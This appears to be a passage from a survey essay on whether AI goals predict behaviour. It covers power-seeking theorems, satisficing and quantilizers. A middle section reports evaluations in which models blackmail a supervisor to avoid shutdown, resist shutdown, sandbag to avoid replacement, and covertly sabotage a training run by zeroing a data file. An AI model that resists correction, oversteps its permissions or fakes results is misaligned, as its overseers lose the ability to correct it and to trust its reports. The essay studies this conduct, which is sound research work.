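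Shah's twitching robot was a perfect maximiser because its utility function could refer to its whole history. The same freedom weakens the case for instrumental convergence, because a goal that can refer to anything can include a dislike of any means. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, so we can't be certain that it would seek it. But he suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should treat attraction to power as just as likely as aversion, so seeking power could still be favoured on balance.

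He shows that nobody can rank every pair of options by power in a way that predicts what random agents choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent veto an outcome, after which each of the other three has a probability of 1/3. The other lets it promote an outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth a utility of 0. It chooses the veto, which has an expected utility of 1, over the promotion, which has 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It chooses the promotion, which has an expected utility of 1/2, over the veto, which has 1/3. A distribution that meets all of Tarsney's requirements can make nearly all agents easy to please, or nearly all hard to please. We therefore need to know something about an agent's final goal,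 or at least about the process that produced it, to predict its choice.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser in his framework would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining that much control, unless its prospects are already very good or seeking power would mean giving up a lot. It predicts much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power means sacrificing other things, such as a quiet private life.

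Having power in this sense need not take any away from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises only when people want different things and won't give way. Predicting that a system will seek power over people therefore requires a premise about what those people want, as well as what the system wants.

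### Where the goals come from

None of the results so far model the process that gives an agent its goal. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements of a reward function, while Gallow and Tarsney draw goals from distributions that represent our ignorance. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal and assume that training gives the agent one of these at random.

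The agent then faces a situation unlike any in training, where it can shut down or carry on. The rewards of states it never visited had no effect on its behaviour in training, so we can rearrange them and the goal will still fit the training record. If a goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward of shutdown with that of a state the agent could keep returning to, and the new goal will favour carrying on, because the agent collects the larger reward repeatedly. With *n* such states to choose from, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. That is 90 per cent for nine states, the same fraction as in the simple example when B leads to nine outcomes.

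Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this requires. The agent must learn a goal, there must be finitely many states and actions, and future rewards must count almost as much as present ones. The agent must also be unable to return to any state it visited in training. Finally, rewards can't be negative, because the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once. If it received a negative reward at every step it kept running, shutting down would stop the losses.

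The assumption that training picks a goal at random is the hardest to accept, and one of the argument's own examples counts against it. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's training, but so do countless goals that assign arbitrary rewards to the new levels. If training had picked one of those at random, the agent would probably have headed for some arbitrary spot. Instead, it kept following a simple pattern that had worked in training.

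Our predictions should therefore depend on which patterns training favours. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because a system with such goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Thorstad expects reasonably well-chosen training to produce dangerous values much less often than a count of rearrangements suggests. Both claims are about training, so we can't use the theorems to decide between them. If training makes shutdown the most attractive outcome for 95 per cent of the systems that face this choice, only 5 per cent will avoid it, however many other outcomes are open to them.

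## Will a system take a step because it would serve its goal?

A system might shut down when asked even if staying switched on would make it more likely to reach its goal. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. Thorstad argues that this inference needs separate support.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad distinguishes three claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or power, would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power.

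An agent usually has several goals, and a step that serves one may damage another. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He does pursue money modestly, since he hopes to receive his salary every month. Few people go as far as robbery, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity. So Goal Pursuit could be true even if Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is false.

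The robbery example leaves out the risk of failure and the effort involved. Another of Gallow's examples includes both. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. He warns that "the system has an incentive to get more computing power" is ambiguous. It can mean that having the computing power would help the system, or that trying to get it would be rational. The first is easier to establish, but only the second helps predict what the system will do.

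Having more resources can help a system reach its goal even when trying to get them would lower its chances. Suppose a system has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its only goal with the computers it has, and would have a 90 per cent chance with twice as many. It can try to take the extra computers without permission, but if its operators notice, they will switch it off and it will certainly fail. If there is a 50 per cent chance that they notice, the attempt gives it a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 per cent chance of reaching the goal, so it does better to leave the computers alone. The attempt improves its chances only if the probability of escaping notice is above two thirds.

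Other values further increase the benefit a step must offer before a system will take it. If the chance of escaping notice is 80 per cent, the attempt gives a 72 per cent chance of success, 12 points more than not trying. A system that also cares about staying within its permissions will still not try if that matters more to it than the extra 12 points.

### What it means to promote a goal

Bostrom argues that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources, because doing so promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that nobody can assess this claim without an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main accounts supports Bostrom's claim.

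On the probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. One option is the chance of success if the agent did nothing. But if a job applicant will get the job by sitting still and lose it by sending a follow-up email, sitting still promotes his goal without making success more likely than doing nothing would. Another option is the chance of success if the agent didn't take that particular action. Suppose, though, that the applicant will get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and that he would write to one if he didn't write to the other. Writing to the head of department then guarantees him the job but makes no difference to his chances, because he would otherwise have written to the dean.

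A third answer is to compare the chance of success just after the action with the chance just before it. Sharadin imagines a conscientious academic who will very probably publish regularly and so has a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing only occasionally would lower that chance to 75 per cent, so by this standard it would count as working against tenure, even though it would leave him with a far better chance than not publishing at all.

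Sharadin's remedy is to name the alternative. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Bostrom's claim is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the alternative, B. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is worrying only if an agent is likely to face that choice. Similarly, almost any goal gives a man called Brett a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but his neighbours need to worry only if those are often his only options. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be more alarming, but many goals don't provide one. For example, Sharadin is no more likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum with a million dollars than with one.

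On the other account, which is about fit, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world more like the world the goal describes. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes that goal, but owning a power station doesn't. Resources therefore promote a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. This rules out Bostrom's conclusion, but it also makes fit a poor guide to what a planner will do. People pack for a trip to Paris even though packing doesn't make the world fit the goal of being there any better. Defenders of the fit account usually add that raising the probability of success counts too, which brings back the question of which alternative to compare the action with.

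Some goals have no natural stopping point, such as calculating the digits of pi. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Pursuing extreme resources is also harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways, so an agent may do better not to try, even if having them would serve its goal.

Naming the alternative seems right for prediction, because an agent always chooses among particular options. But doing so is less reassuring than Sharadin suggests. A system that receives a shutdown request may have only two options that matter, to comply or to resist. And an agent that maximises its chance of success will act even on a difference far too small to notice in the gum example.

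### Lower costs and missing values

People who think a system will take a step because it would serve its goal can reply that a very capable agent would risk less by taking it. In the example with the computers, raising the system's chance of escaping notice from 50 to 80 per cent made the attempt worthwhile. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point in answer to a critic who compared AI systems to rival states. States with conflicting goals often live in peace because each fears the damage the other could do, but humanity may have no way to deter systems vastly more powerful than itself. They add that people may constantly replace AI systems and frustrate their goals, which would give the systems more reason to seek safety and power. Their argument requires only that instrumental convergence lower the probability that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points, and they don't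 claim that it makes disaster inevitable.

Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want. Anyone who says that a superintelligence could acquire resources with little drawback is therefore assuming something about its desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open. He imagines a system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. However clever it is, stopping to improve its own mind or hoard resources would delay the delivery.

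This argument works well against claims about time and effort, but less well against claims about risk, because a more capable system is more likely to get away with taking the computers, whatever its goal. But greater capability may also make those computers unnecessary. If the improved system already has an 80 per cent chance of success with its own computers, it should not take the others if doing so would lower that chance to 72 per cent.

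Defenders can also reply that Thorstad doesn't rob banks because of values he acquired growing up among people, and that a system trained on results may have none of those values. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One simple agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is also misaligned, and it poses little danger. The argument for catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad thinks this much less likely in language models, which have learned from text on nearly everything people know. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to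 speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what the same model will do when it has tools and a task to complete. Researchers have since tested that behavior more directly.

### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated company settings. Fortune (2025) reported that the models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes turned to blackmail or corporate espionage when they couldn't meet their goals ethically. In the best-known scenario, Claude 4 read fictional emails which implied that a supervisor was having an affair and was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

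The researchers used two kinds of pressure, a threat of replacement and a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threat alone produced harmful actions, and that the goal conflict, without any threat, was enough to make models leak confidential documents. Rules in the instructions reduced blackmail but did not prevent it. The blackmail rate also depended heavily on whether the model thought the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was a test.

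Other experiments also suggest that an explicit goal makes a difference. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding a long-term goal to the model's context pushed the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing an objective, to between 74 and 81 per cent in four models. (All four, which include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far weaker than current ones.)

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model resorted to blackmail because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do, rather than because it worked out what would serve its goal. The vast majority of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which hadn't covered this kind of situation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other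 than Claude, even though changing the name doesn't make sabotage more useful.

The researchers then changed the training but kept the scenarios that tempted the model to do harm. Before this training, the model took the harmful option in an average of 22 per cent of runs across scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a similar opportunity reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice was even more effective for the amount of data used.

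In all these runs, the harmful act would have served the assigned goal as well as before, but the model usually stopped doing it. That supports Thorstad's view that other motives can keep a system from doing what would serve its goal. It also supports his opponents, because the earlier model had been through a lot of safety training and still lacked whatever was needed to prevent the act.

Motives beyond a system's assigned goal don't always make it safer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI company is about to train a model in a way that removes its internal representations of introspection. The agent running the project finds in the records that it has already objected and that the team has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly, although someone who knew only its assignment would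 have predicted that it would carry out the training as planned. In one run it replaced a data file with zeros, so that the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing.

The other 11 models interfered covertly once in 220 runs, although many of them blocked or changed the work and told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking the models by these figures. They found the scenario by searching for failures and adjusted it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

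### Resisting shutdown

Claims that AI systems already resist shutdown rest largely on a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines. Schlatter's team gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

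Two Google DeepMind researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, then made the instructions even clearer. When they told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the operators were shutting the models down to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model that was trying to survive should have resisted more after being told that. It seems more likely that the models had taken "finish the problems" to be the most important instruction.

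A survival simulation in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Agents were told to fetch treasure beyond a lethal poison zone, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for the treasure every time.

Later tests do find behaviour that looks self-protective. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents the same replacement decision to a model twice, once as the system facing termination and once as the candidate to replace it. Biased models favour whichever system they are playing, especially when the replacement is less than 2 per cent better. But the candidate's role is to argue for its own installation, so some of this may be advocacy rather than self-protection.

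*SurvAIval* tests actions as well as words. A simulated user hands an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access to a system. Across 15 models, Zhang and colleagues found self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their broad definition includes protesting before complying and handing the decision back to the user, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43 per cent of its cases. Still, in 70 per cent of the episodes classed as self-preservation, the step the user needed never happened.

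The agents' behaviour depended on what they stood to lose. Across 12 scenarios, they blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when they faced permanent deletion and in 12 per cent when they faced only restriction. In another test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes if a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, against 5 per cent if the score had no such consequence. This is hard to reconcile with the DeepMind result, unless the models or the clarity of the instructions explain the difference.

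Agents also resisted on behalf of others. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, but in 54 per cent if the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were at least as likely to resist a cost cut that removed an ordinary tool (64 per cent) as one that removed the agent itself (51 per cent). Someone who attributed all this resistance to a drive to survive would mispredict what the agent does when its own survival is not at stake.

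*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came closest to testing whether agents take a step because it serves the goal. It gave ten models routine office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving another team's credits. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those 86. Telling agents that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

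Sharadin's comparison of alternatives fits this result well. While the official procedure works, the shortcut adds little to the chance of success. When the procedure is blocked, an agent that doesn't take the shortcut fails. Even so, agents refrained in at least 59 per cent of the 210 runs with a blocked procedure, a figure that assumes all 86 shortcuts happened in those runs.

Resistance is rarer still when a stop request interrupts ordinary work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded programming sessions and let the agent check whether each one carried a genuine signature. Across seven models, agents failed to comply with 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of requests in three collections of sessions. In all three, they complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled. This would be expected if they were carrying on for the sake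 of the task, since a cancelled task gives no reason to continue.

Some refusals had more to do with doubt about who was asking. In one collection, the agent called the request suspicious in 39 per cent of non-compliant responses. When the researchers removed the signature check, Claude Fable 5's non-compliance in that collection rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Fable 5 also ignored all but one of 32 fake stop requests hidden in files it read, whereas the more obedient Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 26. But doubt about the sender can't explain every case. In the sessions taken from real developers' work, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. And when a message told Kimi K3 to stop because its budget was nearly spent, it replied, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

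### What contrived scenarios can show

The blackmail scenario gives a model a compromising secret, a deadline and few options other than blackmail. Anthropic itself emphasised that it had set up the tests to force the models to act in certain ways. Such a test can refute the claim that a model would never blackmail anyone, and researchers can learn what makes blackmail more likely by changing one detail at a time. But the test can't show how often a model would blackmail someone in real use, because that depends on how often it would face a similar situation.

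The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends these tests but calls for a way to measure how strongly a prompt encourages drastic action. Researchers could then compare their own prompts with those that businesses write. At present, the 26 per cent in *SurvAIval* and the roughly 2 per cent in *ShutdownMod* measure different things, since the first counts protests and delays over a whole conversation and the second counts responses to a single request to stop.

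The tests also provide little evidence about catastrophe. Thorstad points out that continuing with some maths problems harms nobody. A system that keeps working on them might well stop if continuing would kill people, because most of its other goals would then give it reason to stop, but a system without those goals might not. Schlatter's experiment can't distinguish between these two kinds of system.

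A scenario also becomes less informative once developers train against it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on them.

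## What changes if the system settles for a good enough result?

Most arguments from a system's goal to its behaviour assume that it takes whichever option serves the goal best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that people can't choose this way. They would have to value every possible outcome, know how likely each one is under each option, and compare them all. Simon saw no evidence that anyone does this when a choice is at all complicated. He estimated that eight moves by each player in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways, yet he could analyse two such positions by looking at fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

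### Threshold, search and stopping rule

In Simon's alternative, which he later called satisficing, the chooser examines options one at a time. It takes the first one that meets a threshold and stops searching.

One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose one buyer will offer $16,000 and another $25,000. The seller takes whichever offer comes first and never hears the other, so the order of the offers changes the price by $9,000. With a threshold of $20,000, the seller would get $25,000 in either order. The seller's goal is a good price in all of these cases, so the goal alone doesn't tell us what the house will sell for.

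The buyers determine the order of the options in a house sale, but in chess the order depends on how the player thinks. Simon notes that a player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for others. When there are several, it is very hard to predict which one the player will choose, because we have no theory of the order in which players examine moves.

The threshold can also move. Simon suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, though a more persistent chooser may look for new options instead of lowering it. The threshold may also be the result of a calculation. Suppose the seller must sell within three days and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day, the seller has to take whatever is offered, which is $15,000 on average, so on the second day it makes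 sense to accept anything above $15,000. A seller who follows this rule can expect $16,250 on average after rejecting the first offer, so $16,250 is the best threshold for the first day. Someone who watches the seller accept $17,000 on the first day can't tell whether the seller did this calculation or just thought $17,000 was enough.

In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon explains why economists had been able to ignore how agents think. If an agent always does what is best for its goals, its goals and environment determine its behaviour. Without that assumption, we also need to know the procedure it uses to decide.

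### Eight moves instead of six

The robot's route on the grid is harder to predict if it settles for one that is good enough. There are 20 shortest routes to the square three to the right and three up, each taking six moves. Suppose the robot accepts any route that first reaches the square within eight moves. This adds 480 routes of eight moves, for a total of 500. If all 500 are equally likely, an observer who knows the goal and the threshold has 9.0 bits of uncertainty about the route, up from 4.3 when the robot takes only shortest routes.

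The observer also can no longer rule out a move left or down, which a robot taking a shortest route never makes. Of the 500 acceptable routes, 35 begin with a move left and 35 with a move down, so there is a 14 per cent chance that the robot's first step takes it away from its goal. The observer can still predict that the robot will make no more than one move left or down in total, because a route with two would be at least ten moves long, which is too long to be acceptable.

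The 9.0 bits figure depends on all 500 routes being equally likely, which is an assumption about how the robot searches. Suppose instead that it goes through sequences of moves in dictionary order (down, left, right, up) and takes the first one that works. It will always go down once, right three times and up four times. If it tries all the shorter sequences before the longer ones, it will always go right three times and up three times. The goal and the threshold haven't changed, but an observer who knows the search order can predict every move in both cases, including the step down, which is in the wrong direction.

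### Best options and unbeaten options

Some agents have no best option. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other option, from a maximal one, to which no other option is preferred. The two are usually the same if the agent can compare every pair of options. If it cannot compare some pairs, there may be maximal options but no optimal one.

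Sen discusses Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If it can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal. But both are maximal, and starving is not, since either haystack would be better. The donkey therefore has a reason to eat from one, even though it has no reason to pick that one over the other.

The person with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album is in a similar position if they can choose the egg, the egg and a dollar, or the album. They can't rank the album against the egg, with or without the dollar, so no option is best, and assuming they will take the best one doesn't help us predict their choice. If we assume only that they will take an option that no other option beats, we can rule out the egg alone, since the egg and a dollar is better, but they could still take either of the other two.

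A satisficer might take the egg alone if that is good enough. So an incomplete ranking and a low threshold both leave an agent some freedom, but only the low threshold lets it choose an option it likes less than another available one.

### What satisficing rules out

If a satisficer can choose something worse than the best, we might wonder whether any choice could show that it isn't satisficing. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, worked out which patterns are possible. In his model, the options that an agent finds acceptable on a menu A are

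C(A) = {*x* in A : *f*(*x*) ≥ θ(A)}

where *f*(*x*) is the utility of option *x* and θ(A) is the threshold for that menu. Maximising is the special case in which the threshold always equals the highest utility available.

Tyson gives an example with four options, which we can call water, tea, juice and coffee, with utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. When all four are available, the agent accepts anything except water. When water is removed, it accepts only coffee. A maximiser could not behave like this, because an option that is among the best of four must still be among the best when one of the others is removed. Tyson attributes the behaviour to people noticing fewer of their own preferences when a menu is long. With one fewer drink to consider, the agent notices that it likes coffee more than tea.

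The ranking has to stay the same however much the threshold changes between menus. If an agent accepts tea and rejects juice on one menu, it can't accept juice and reject tea on another. Tyson's full theory also limits the threshold, which can vary only in ways that fit his explanation. Suppose the agent would accept either tea or juice when those are the only drinks. If water is added and tea is still acceptable, juice must be too. The theory also rules out circular choices between pairs, like those of the person who paid a penny to swap pizza slices.

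To apply these tests, an observer has to know every option the agent would have accepted, but usually sees only the one it chose. The theory deliberately doesn't say which acceptable option an agent will pick, and Tyson suggests that advertising or the way a shop displays its goods might determine the choice. This makes satisficing very easy to attribute, because if the threshold is low enough, every option is acceptable and any series of choices fits. Saying that an agent satisfices with some unspecified threshold then predicts no more than Shah's utility function for the twitching robot. The attribution becomes useful once we have separate evidence about the threshold or the search.

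### Would a satisficer be safer?

A robot that maximises its chance of delivering coffee can nearly always raise that chance a little by taking another precaution, such as guarding its power supply or locking out anyone who might switch it off. A robot that accepts any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success doesn't need these extra precautions. Satisficing, or settling for a good enough result, therefore looks like a promising way to avoid extreme behaviour.

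Settling for a good enough result works only if the threshold applies to how the system chooses its actions as well as to its goal. "Deliver one cup of coffee" is a modest goal, but a robot that maximises the probability of delivering one cup still benefits from every extra precaution.

Even a well-placed threshold excludes only plans that are too unlikely to succeed. If locking everyone out of the building gives a 99.9 per cent chance of delivering the coffee, that plan is acceptable too. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a related point in a 2011 forum post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A capable satisficer could build a maximiser with the same goal, or turn itself into one. If that is easy and reliable, the expected result will meet the threshold.

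The title of Armstrong's post claims more than this argument supports. A satisficer has no reason to prefer building a maximiser to walking over to the coffee machine, since both are good enough. Its choice depends on which plan it considers first, or on how it picks among acceptable plans. So the threshold doesn't determine whether the robot is safe or dangerous.

### Rules that can be redirected

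Turner and Tadepalli show that the tendency to keep options open, which Turner and colleagues had proved for optimal policies, doesn't depend on maximising. In their version of the Pac-Man example, the player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. As with any three outcomes, a maximiser avoids the one on its own in four of the six ways of assigning the utilities. Now suppose the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and consider a satisficer that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives in the two cases where death gets the 0, and it has an even chance in the other four. Averaged over all six cases, both players survive with a probability of 2/3. (The paper's caption counts four cases in which the satisficer is more likely to survive than die, but the numbers above it show two, with four ties.)

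The averages match because both rules depend only on the utilities. Over all the ways of assigning utilities to the three outcomes, any such rule picks each outcome equally often. Two of the outcomes involve staying alive, so even a player that always picked the worst outcome would survive in four of the six cases.

The theorem requires the decision rule to be retargetable. Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger one. Whenever the rule favours A, there must be *n* ways of rearranging the utilities that each make it favour B. No two of these rearrangements, from the same or different starting points, may give the same result. The rule then favours B under at least *n* times as many arrangements as it favours A. In the Pac-Man example *n* is 2, because we can swap the utility of death with that of either fruit. Any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options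 meets the condition if B contains *n* copies of A. This roughly means that relabelling outcomes can turn A into *n* separate parts of B.

A rule isn't retargetable if it always chooses the same thing or is too weak to reach the other outcomes. DQN, an early deep learning algorithm, could not get out of the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards could have redirected it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that increasingly capable agents will therefore tend to seek power. Thorstad's objection to counting rearrangements also applies here, since we can't learn from the count which utilities a system is likely to have.

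A satisficer that considers options in a fixed order may also escape the theorem, because its choice no longer depends only on utilities. A robot that always considers the usual trip to the coffee machine first will make that trip whenever it is good enough, no matter how we rearrange the utilities of the more drastic plans, so its search order protects people from those plans.

### Quantilizers

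Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision rule called the quantilizer that favours ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as what human traders do. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of what the traders do. With *q* = 1, it simply imitates the traders, and as *q* approaches 0, it approaches a maximiser limited to things a trader might do.

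Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the property that makes this rule safer. Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding everything outside the top fraction *q* means scaling up the remaining probabilities by 1/*q*, so

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost of the action that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure. The quantilizer's expected cost is

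Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (D(*a*)/*q*) *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the expected cost under D.

Suppose gardeners crossing the grid step on the flower bed in 1 per cent of their walks. A robot that quantilizes over their walks with *q* = 0.1 will step on it at most 10 per cent of the time. The robot that picked at random among the shortest routes to the diagonal square stepped on it 45 per cent of the time.

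This derivation doesn't use the goal. The 10 per cent limit holds whether the robot wants to reach the diagonal square or only to stand in the flower bed. In the second case, the walks through the flowers all fall in the top tenth, so the robot tramples them exactly 10 per cent of the time. An evaluator who knew the rule and the trusted distribution could therefore state the limit without identifying the goal, but one who knew only that the robot wants to reach the diagonal square could not.

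The protection gets weaker as the task gets harder. If people succeed at something once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer needs a *q* of around one in a billion to do it reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the usual expected harm. The protection also requires a trusted distribution that favours ordinary behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes, because such a distribution gives drastic outcomes the same probability as any others.

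The risk also depends on whether the system quantilizes over single actions or whole plans. Suppose a crash takes three reckless trades in a row, and human traders make each one independently 1 per cent of the time, so they cause a crash once in a million sequences. A system that quantilizes each trade separately with *q* = 0.1 could make each reckless trade 10 per cent of the time and cause a crash once in a thousand sequences. If it quantilizes over complete sequences instead, it will cause a crash at most once in 100,000 sequences.

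### When the bound fails

Carey examines what happens when the unmeasured effects of an action can be good as well as bad. Call their total the implicit reward. Suppose half of what the demonstrators do has an implicit reward of +100 and the other half −100, so the average is zero and the demonstrations look harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might select exactly the bad half and lose 100. In general, if the demonstrators' average implicit reward is at least −*k* and no action has one above *c*, the quantilizer's expected implicit reward is at least

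−*k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

With *k* = 0, *c* = 100 and *q* = 0.5, this gives −100, as in the example. If the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good, the loss can be arbitrarily large, and Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

He also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the measured score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but scored points for being further to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards but scored points for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game where the designer wanted a high score without the known trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces indefinitely. In all three, an agent trained to maximise the measured score got a high score but did badly at the real task, and quantilizers that learned from recordings of human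 play did better.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the same recordings. Only the hopping robot clearly benefited from quantilizing, and only at *q* = 0.01. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, because using the trick there can only count against the player. But the guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, and Carey's were neural networks that approximated one from a limited number of recordings (380 for pinball).

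## Can a system's goal be read off from its choices?

To predict anything from a system's goal, we first have to find out the goal, and often the main evidence is what the system chooses. Economists have long faced the same problem with people. As Baccelli (2013) recounts in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, Paul Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he wanted a theory of behaviour free of any trace of the concept of utility. Economists would observe people's choices and infer how they rank the options, instead of assuming a ranking and predicting choices from it.

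### The weak axiom

Suppose a robot can fetch coffee or tea, and it fetches coffee. Economists would say it has revealed a preference for coffee over tea. This only redescribes the choice unless it also implies something about other choices. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, as stated in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009), it does. An agent that chooses *x* and rejects *y* on one menu will not choose *y* on any other menu that contains *x*. So if we add juice to the menu, the robot may bring coffee or juice but not tea.

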